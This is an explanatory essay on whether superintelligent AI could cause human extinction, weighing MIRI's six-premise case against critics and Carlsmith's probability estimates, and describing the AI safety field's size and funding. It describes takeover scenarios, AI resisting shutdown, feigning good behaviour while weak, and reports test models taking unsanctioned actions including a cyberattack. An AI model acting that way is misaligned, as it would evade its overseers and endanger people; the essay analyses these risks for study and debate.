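# Whether superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and whether specialist researchers should lead its prevention

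## Superintelligence, extinction and the researchers who warn of them

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including research and strategy. Nobody has built one, though the leading AI companies are working towards it. Some AI researchers argue that such a system could kill everyone, and some of them think it probably would. Some also believe that the few people who understand the technical problem have a special duty to prevent this. Other researchers reject one or both of these claims.

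The words "nearly every" in that definition exclude programs like AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying any human, but could do nothing else. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's researchers take Go as a hint that machines will not stay at the human level for long once they reach it. The example is only suggestive, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike science and politics.

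By December 2026 AI had moved much closer to that description but did not yet meet it. The leading models worked as agents. Given a goal, they planned the steps, wrote and ran code and checked the results, often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling every seven months. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models in September 2026, and that it was already training a successor to Astra, then its most powerful public model. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including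 a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI safety, stressed in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) that fears of extinction concern what current systems may turn into, not the systems as they are now.

### How a model is made, and what can go wrong

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it. Engineers call these numbers parameters. The calculation takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. At first the parameters are random, and the guesses are useless. Training improves them. A program feeds the model a passage, compares its guess with the word that really came next, and works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value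 would have made the error smaller. It then moves every parameter a tiny distance in the better direction:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later, developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the same parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

No one writes the model's behaviour line by line. Developers do write documents that set out how they want a model to act, but they use these to train the model, which does not execute them the way a computer executes a program. An expert whom Fenwick and Qureshi quote describes such systems as "grown more than they are built". So when a model does something strange, there is no faulty line of code to look up, and its makers have to test it to find out what they have made.

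Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Fenwick and Qureshi, who write for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, give an example. Researchers trained an AI to win a simple video-game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. When they later moved the coin off the shortest path, the AI veered after it and sometimes lost the race. Going for the coin had earned the same score during training as going for the win, so the scores could not show which one the AI had learned to pursue. The mistake is harmless in a video game, but the people who warn of extinction fear the same kind of mistake in a system able to outplan its makers.

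How fast such a system might arrive depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do better research. MIRI contrasts this with the human brain, whose growth was slowed by the width of the birth canal, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. TheSPEED of this loop is disputed because research also needs experiments and hardware, which take time. Some people in the industry already treat this as a practical concern. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies (the firms that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

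### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction means the death of every human being. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people survive. For example, people might live on, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems run the economy and the armies and no one can take back control of either. Extinction always involves disempowerment, because no one is left to control anything, so the probability of disempowerment is always at least as high as the probability of extinction.

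This distinction matters when reading the estimates in circulation. Philosophers use the term "existential risk" for both outcomes, and many surveys put them into a single question. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes". The answer rose to 10 per cent when the question specified a loss of control over advanced AI. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone. A respondent who answered 5 per cent might have assigned nearly all of that probability to extinction, or nearly none. Yet Nolan sets the 10 per cent beside a close figure from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who was estimating specifically the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

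### Sixty years of warnings

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a cleverer machine, which could design a cleverer one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to let them keep control of it, and most of the later argument is about that condition.

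In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. For years its small staff worked on how to design a "friendly" AI. The subject reached a wider readership largely through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. By 2023 and 2024 MIRI's staff had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and they turned from the technical problem to persuading governments and the public to halt that development.

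The warning gained credibility on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger the whole world should make it a priority to reduce. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than a hundred professors of AI and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever also signed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes them as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

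The signatories gave no probability or date, and they did not say how AI might kill everyone, what governments should do about it, or who should take charge. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1 per cent could sign in good conscience, as could someone who thought it was 95 per cent. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the worry had reached the centre of the field by 2023, but weak evidence about how large the risk is.

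MIRI's own position is far stronger. Its researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made this case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan pointed out that this time senior people still at the company agreed in public. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote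 in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is his impression of colleagues and is not based on a survey.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of the US Congress, mostly Democrats, who called within days for urgent action. In Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security specialists argue that the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight but not panic.

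### Who the specialists are

Hubinger and Marks belong to a small profession of specialists, researchers who work mainly on the technical safety of advanced AI. Some do interpretability research, which examines the inside of a trained model to find out which calculations produce which behaviour. Others test models for dangerous abilities, or design monitoring meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Not everyone who warns of extinction is a specialist in this sense. Coxon, for example, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

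Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers depend on who is counted. In September 2025, organisations with a declared interest in AI safety had about 620 people working full-time on technical safety in 68 groups, and about 490 working on policy, governance and advocacy. The 2022 estimates were roughly 300 and 100. These totals come largely from organisations' websites. They leave out academics who do safety work under another name and miss many Chinese groups, but they include some people at broad institutes whose work has little to do with advanced AI.

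The technical total had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, which would bring it to about 750 by late 2026. That may well be too low, because training programmes expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellows in 2026 alone, although it is unclear how many of them will find posts in so small a field.

Other estimates differ because they define the field differently. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested in March 2026 that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. 80,000 Hours, quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, puts the number working on the most important risks from advanced AI at a few thousand. Even the largest of these estimates is about the size of the staff of one big environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which employs between 3,000 and 4,000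 people.

Specialists work at the frontier companies, at independent nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, in university groups, and for governments, where the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest employers. People move between these employers. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, had both joined METR.

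The companies pay their own safety staff, in some cases partly in shares (Coxon gave up equity by leaving). Olson judged their spending on safety roles to be close to "a rounding error" beside what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Outside the companies and governments, most of the money comes from philanthropy, and the amount is rising very fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that a small grantmaker in the field keeps up to date, gives these figures for the six largest funders as of November 2026:

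| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advises major donors and runs its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit that does not seek donations |
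| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |

Including the smaller funders on Manifund's list, the 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, up from less than $600 million in 2025. Both sums are rough because funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice. The 2026 figures are also partly forecasts. For example, the OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of the grants it described in June.

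Figures from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, show the same rise. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 combines two Coefficient Giving funds that cover a somewhat different range of work.) In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, its largest ever for AI safety, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

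A single foundation, funded mainly by one couple, supplies more than half of the philanthropic money on Manifund's list, and many of the specialists it does not support are paid by the companies whose products worry them. Some funders have tried to distance themselves from the industry. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it would donate any stake it acquires in AI companies to a malaria charity. The specialists' sources of funding matter a good deal to how far other people should trust them to manage the danger, though they have no bearing on whether the specialists are right about it.

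That leaves the questions of how likely AI is to cause human extinction and who should lead the effort to prevent it. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone who thinks the danger is grave may still want elected governments, rather than a thousand or so researchers on company or foundation salaries, to decide what risks everyone else will run, while a person who considers extinction very unlikely may be content to leave any remaining concern to those who study it full-time.

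## The case that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

MIRI's leaders put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. Yudkowsky has gone higher, once telling the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls that degree of confidence premature. Many researchers think advanced AI is dangerous without believing extinction is nearly this likely, so MIRI's leaders have to explain why the danger would be close to certain.

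The main statements of it are the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's essay *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list for readers who already know the basics. Between them they rely on six premises:

1. Training selects for behaviour and does not fix the goals behind it.
2. Any AI system capable enough to be a superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently, whatever gets in the way.
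3. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any goal gives an AI system reason to treat people as an obstacle or a resource (instrumental convergence).
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
6. No one could repair the first serious failure, because no one would survive it.

Yudkowsky's claim is narrower in some ways than his critics suppose. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks the problem has a solution, and says that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he doesn't expect anyone to discover what that textbook would contain in time, and without a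 chance to fail first.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well. Suppose it could produce either a model that has honesty among its goals or one that gives honest answers only because they get high ratings, and would lie if lies were rated higher. As long as the people doing the rating can spot a lie, both models behave the same way and get the same score, so the scoring does not favour the first. The two would behave differently only later, in a situation where a lie would succeed.

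MIRI's researchers divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. Stories about genies and careless wishes illustrate the outer problem, but MIRI's researchers consider the inner one more basic because developers cannot yet give a system a goal of their choosing and have it last.

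Yudkowsky adds a reason to expect the gap to widen as systems improve. A model with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. But training doesn't correct a goal that works on every training case and leads to bad behaviour elsewhere, because the goal causes no errors during training. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over into new situations much better than its good behaviour does.

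His main evidence is human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, far more consistently than any developer could, natural selection favoured organisms by a single measure. That measure was inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. Yet the people it produced do not pursue fitness. They have a taste for sugar and fat, a desire for sex, and many other drives that tended to increase fitness in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Once they were able to, people invented artificial sweeteners, which provide sweetness without the energy, and contraception, which allows sex without the children. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, says that a creature that did pursue fitness would never invent the condom, and would stop eating fatty food once it learned that the food no longer helped it reproduce.

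The timing also matters to him. The link between human drives and reproduction survived farming, but modern technology broke much of it in one burst, late in human history, after people had become generally capable. An observer who had watched humans for their first 40,000 years would have seen little sign of trouble.

This analogy supports the premise that training does not determine an AI's goals, and its timing gives some support to the idea that early good behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour. It has no bearing on whether an AI would treat people as obstacles or whether it would defeat them. Critics have disputed several parts of the analogy.

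One difference, as Kraus points out, is that no engineer supervised evolution, pausing it to check how things were going and adding clever test cases. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes its analogy for a similar reason, which is that a dog breeder has a result in mind and chooses which animals to breed from. I think most readers would find this comparison fairer, but it has limits.

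Dog breeders also select on behaviour, and no dog has ever planned better than its breeder. MIRI's researchers similarly argue that training a tiger not to bite teaches it which actions bring the whip, but does not make it care about the trainer's life.

Evolution and AI training also differ in what the learner is exposed to. Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, observes that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have come to value it, whereas language models encounter human values on nearly every page of their training text. MIRI replies that knowing about values is different from having them, and that a system can pass an ethics test without caring about the answers. That is true, but it answers only part of Pope's point. Developers at least have a concept to work with, which evolution did not, even if they cannot be sure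 the model has adopted it as a goal.

The training method differs as well. MIRI's researchers accept that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but they think both find simple solutions that work and then build on them. Yudkowsky has less patience with this objection. He says that human evolution is the only known case in which an outside process of selection produced a general intelligence, and that people who set it aside are ignoring the one warning available. The trouble is that one case cannot yield a rate. It shows that a selection process can produce a mind with other goals, which is a good reason not to trust training blindly, but it cannot show that this happens 99 times in 100. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book rests on this analogy where it ought to have evidence. (They published the piece through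 their own AI company, Mechanize, and have a commercial interest in the answer.)

Collier makes a broader complaint in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk. Yudkowsky worked out most of his theory between 2005 and 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand and thought little of neural networks. He argued then that an AI's values would warp as it rewrote itself. Developers now grow AI systems through training, and he and Soares argue that this process makes the systems' values alien. Collier finds it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same when the method changed so completely. She adds that when chatbots have misbehaved, the motives have been human ones. Some flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people talking and makes money.

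Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the basic dynamics of superintelligence are the same however someone builds it. Collier expects that answer and asks why, in that case, they spend a chapter on how current systems are grown. Her objection does not refute their argument, which may still be good even though it is old. But it does weaken their claim to near certainty, because if their estimate did not change when models trained on human writing replaced hand-written programs, it is hard to know what finding would change it.

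### Why a capable system would persist

MIRI's researchers use the word "goal" without implying feelings. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a goal in their sense because it steers the board towards a win. If its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop trying to win. The researchers expect the same behaviour from any system that can finish long, complicated work. Obstacles keep arising in such work, so the system needs the skill to find a way round each one and a tendency to keep going until it does. Companies train for both because customers will pay for them.

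In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected part of this argument. He wrote that the pessimists implicitly assume a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far messier than that. In his account, a model learns a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text it is trained to predict, and later training mostly selects among them. Developers can also teach it how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. If he is right, power-seeking is one of many strange habits a model might acquire, and it is not inevitable.

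Yudkowsky's answer is that the number of goals makes no difference. He writes about AIs that want only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain. Suppose instead that a system ranks outcomes by a sum:

value = (2 × paperclips) + (3 × staples) + (1,000 × giant mechanical clocks)

A system that always took the action with the highest expected total would still turn everything it could reach into paperclips, staples or clocks. No term in that total refers to people, so adding a hundred more terms of the same kind would not protect anyone.

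This deals with "single" and "narrow", but Amodei's stronger word was "coherent". He doubts that models add up outcomes and maximise the total at all. Byrnes (2026) addresses that doubt in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are not ruthless, because they learned mainly by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless. But he thinks imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that going further requires a system that searches for whatever actions bring about a desired result. In his view, such a search turns harmless aims into alarming ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make happiness as probable as possible, which the system could satisfy by drugging the human. He concludes that either language models stall and some other method reaches superintelligence,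 or someone changes language models until they search in this way. In both cases, he expects ruthlessness unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

The argument is a reason why mild behaviour in current models may be weak evidence about how later ones will behave. Its weak point is the assumption that nothing useful lies between imitation and ruthless search. One reader replied to Byrnes that a model which starts by imitating humans, and then learns by trial and error, might become very good at getting results while keeping humanlike aims. People, for example, pursue results and still have social instincts. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people those instincts and no one knows how to give them to an AI. The issue had become practical by late 2026, with OpenAI announcing new mathematics from one of its models. Either imitation can produce more than Byrnes thought, or trial and error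 already accounted for more of the models' ability. Experiments on trained models can help show which is true and how it affects the models' goals.

### Why people would be in the way

The next two premises predate the AI systems they are now applied to. Bostrom (2012) stated the first, the orthogonality thesis, as the claim that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, with some caveats. The thesis is meant to counter the assumption that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with birdlike aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. In *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, one of the birds explains that a creature with a different goal isn't mistaken about prime numbers. It doesn't care whether the number of stones is prime, and learning more facts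 would not make it care.

Some people reject the thesis. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that anyone who accepts it in practice cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". Knowledge may well make people more moral, since most start with some concern for others that it can widen, but it is less clear why it would do the same for a mind that started with no such concern.

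A more damaging objection is that the thesis, even if true, doesn't show that dangerous minds are likely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanation from the theory's own supporters, is clear that the thesis says only that such minds are possible, not which of them researchers will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who warn about AI of treating the possible as likely. Econlib (2016) argued against Yudkowsky that no creature, humanity included, is "automatically nice", so the lack of a guarantee is a flimsy reason for alarm. The same writer did find it plausible that AIs have a "non-trivial chance" of being dangerously un-nice, which is about as much as the thesis can support on its own.

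MIRI's researchers try to fill this gap in the argument by comparing the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose. Most possible goals, they say, would be bad for humans, so not knowing which goal an AI will have is no reason to feel safe. But developers train AIs on human text and reject models that behave badly, so an AI's goal is not drawn at random from all possible goals. How much this improves the odds depends on how much control training gives developers, which is the subject of the first premise.

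The argument from instrumental convergence has held up better. *Instrumental Convergence*, also from the book's supplement, compares an AI's aims to car journeys, nearly all of which require stopping for fuel, whatever the destination. Similarly, a system with almost any long-term aim does better with more resources, and worse if someone shuts it down or changes its aim. MIRI once tried to describe mathematically an agent that would neither resist being switched off nor try to get itself switched off, and Yudkowsky reports that the attempt failed.

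MIRI's researchers see three ways that a superintelligent AI could kill people. It might take the matter and energy they need to live. It might kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Or it might expand its factories and power plants until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Soares said in an interview with Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect."

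MIRI's researchers argue that a superintelligence would not necessarily keep people alive as trading partners. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone better at everything gains from trading with someone worse. The researchers answer that this fails when taking is easier than trading, and that people did not go on trading with horses after the car arrived. Many horses were slaughtered and made into glue, though a fair number are still alive because some people like them. *But why would the AI kill us?* accepts this and says an AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them, but only if it preferred them to whatever else it could make from the same atoms.

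An AI could disempower humanity without causing extinction. It could take control of the world's resources for almost any reason, but it would kill everyone only if it hardly cared about people at all, or if its projects left no room for them. If it cared even slightly about human life, it might leave some people alive, though not in charge. According to Collier, people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether it would wipe people out.

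### Who would win

MIRI's researchers ask readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than anyone alive and get through about two hundred years of thought each week. They accept that experiments take time however fast one thinks, but expect a superintelligence to run fewer of them, plan each with great care, and favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which work quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

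Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI called Sable as it steals a copy of itself, gets into laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that people could have stopped it at each step, for instance with better company security or cheap AI models that monitor its messages. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and some could be on the human side. Yudkowsky instead expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would strike a deal among themselves and leave humanity out. His conclusion follows only if developers have failed to align nearly all of them, so it doesn't independently support the claim that humans would lose.

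Amodei, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about many things, thinks that AIs at the level of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. He is mainly unsure whether they would choose to. Whether any AI could then kill every human is a separate, physical question that requires evidence about pathogens, supplies and shelter.

### Only one try

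Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when they study the wreckage of a rocket to improve the next one. He argues that if alignment failed in a superintelligence, no one would survive to learn from the mistake.

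Developers can and do practise on weaker systems, but he objects that they practise under the wrong conditions. No one can train an AI by letting it try to kill its operators and penalising it when it succeeds. Developers have to train it while it is too weak to win, and hope that it still behaves well once it is strong. A system that would seize power if it could, but knows it can't, has good reason to behave well in the meantime. MIRI's researchers compare this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they can be trusted with real power.

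Kraus doubts that there is a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to be fatal. If progress is gradual, each generation of AI will resemble the one before, and methods that worked on the last should mostly work on the next. Safer models could also help researchers align their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds the second claim rather bold, and thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is both clever enough to offer useful ideas and safe enough to consult.

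Collier says that the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, but that the book barely argues for one. The book covers the idea in two sentences of its introduction. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on a fast leap.

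Even if progress is slow, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and no safe test can reproduce its situation exactly. So there would still be a critical try, which people would have to get right the first time. But if that system is only slightly more capable than one they have studied for months, they would have a good deal of relevant experience. The argument therefore needs a sudden leap in capability to show that people would almost certainly fail the critical try, though not to show that there would be one.

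One commenter on MIRI's essay on LessWrong thought an AI takeover would be about "3x less likely" if researchers had three years to work with AIs of roughly human ability before anything clearly superintelligent arrived. This is one person's hunch, but it would lower a 90 per cent estimate of the risk to 30 per cent.

Three years would also give everyone else time to react. Kraus complains that in the book's story, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without question and no government has meaningful rules in place. Job losses, scams or an attack with an AI-designed weapon might prompt people to act long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it because they think humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says defending that claim would take a book of its own.

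### From dangerous to almost certain

If the conclusion needs all six premises, small doubts add up quickly. Someone who gave each of them a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would end up with

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

or slightly better than even odds of extinction. To reach 90 per cent overall, each premise would need a probability of a little over 98 per cent.

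People who find the argument convincing would say this is the wrong way to count. The premises are related, so someone who accepts one has more reason to accept the next, and several are supported by more than one argument. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Byrnes disagrees with some of the book's reasoning but considers its conclusions "overdetermined", meaning that they would survive the loss of a few steps. Extra arguments help if they don't all fail together, but several of these would. If training on human text and human ratings leaves an AI with some lasting regard for people, the trading argument, the rivalry argument and the prediction that other AIs would side against humanity all become much weaker.

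Persistence, orthogonality and instrumental convergence are enough to make a misaligned superintelligence dangerous, and the claim that it would win makes the danger potentially fatal. How often developers would produce a misaligned one depends on the first premise. For extinction to be almost certain, training must almost always produce goals that leave no room for human life. That is a much stronger claim than that training leaves goals uncertain, and the analogy with evolution can't support it. If developers got survivable goals one time in three, the chance that the first superintelligence would kill everyone could be no higher than about 67 per cent, however powerful it was.

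The conclusion also depends on the last premise. A high failure rate is tolerable in most technologies because people find the faults and fix them. It makes everyone's death nearly certain only if the first bad failure is also the final one, and if nothing learned from weaker systems makes that failure much less likely. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting this are serious, but they depend on how abruptly AI becomes capable of taking over, and on how well its good behaviour carries over once it can.

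## The case that the risk is substantial but uncertain

Someone could accept most of MIRI's premises and still think that humanity will probably survive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, both take roughly this view. They see a real chance that AI systems will permanently take control away from people, but their estimates of that chance are well below MIRI's 90 per cent. Both still consider the danger serious enough that they have spent years working on it.

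### Carlsmith's six claims

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

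Carlsmith estimates how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date partly because he and many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. He splits the question into six claims and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier claims are true.

| Claim (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
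| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

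As a single sum:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The 65 per cent for feasibility is his own forecast, which draws on his colleagues' research into the pace of AI. He has some doubt about incentives because collections of specialised tools might handle most tasks, so no one would need a single system that plans.

Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for the difficulty of alignment is far from MIRI's view. He agrees that it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But he thinks developers may only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually face, while they limit its abilities and monitor what it does. He thinks that training strongly against any visible attempt to seize power might help a lot, and that ordinary tests should expose many faults before release. The tests would fail if a system successfully hid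 its aims. A company might also release a system it had doubts about because the profits were large or a rival was close behind.

If such systems are both tempting and badly aligned, Carlsmith thinks someone will probably use them and regret it. He expects smaller accidents to come first, which might frighten governments and companies into acting, but he is pessimistic about international cooperation and points to climate change. He is less sure that the damage would spread to everyone. A trillion-dollar disaster, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human control, and if AI improves slowly, people may have time to correct the problem.

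In the last claim, Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could realistically have, regardless of how many people die. He leaves a 5 per cent chance that permanent disempowerment would not qualify, for instance because the AI systems in charge might create something good. His total is therefore his estimate of the probability of permanent disempowerment, reduced slightly to allow for that chance. He gives no separate figure for extinction.

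The total is very sensitive to the two 40 per cent figures. If someone doubles both, the result is four times as high:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

Two people can agree on four of Carlsmith's six claims and still reach overall probabilities of 5 and 21 per cent. When Carlsmith used his own low and high guesses for each claim, the overall probability ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall figure had risen above 10 per cent, but he didn't revise the six probabilities individually.

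Some of his grounds for doubt have also weakened since 2021. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that planned and finished long jobs, and their models were producing new mathematics. A reader who thinks this settles the claims about feasibility and incentives can set both to 100 per cent. The other four figures multiply to about 10 per cent, twice the original total, even with no change to his estimates about alignment. New evidence on the other claims has also emerged since 2021.

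### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is prone to what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Most people are reluctant to give any claim a probability much above 90 per cent, so each extra step lowers the combined probability, and someone who wanted a low number could get one by splitting the argument into more steps. At 90 per cent each, MIRI's six premises came to 53 per cent, and twelve such premises would come to 28 per cent.

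It is also hard to assume fully that the earlier steps have happened. To judge whether a disaster would spread to the whole world, Carlsmith has to imagine a world where companies have already released misaligned systems and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Because so much has gone wrong in that world, the people running it may be less competent than he would otherwise assume. If he pictures the present world instead, his estimate will be too low.

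Carlsmith discusses both problems. He also accepts that the conclusion could come true by another route, for example if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore calls his total a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two. To test whether the number of steps mattered, he rewrote the argument with three claims and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which again comes to about 5 per cent. This is a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions.

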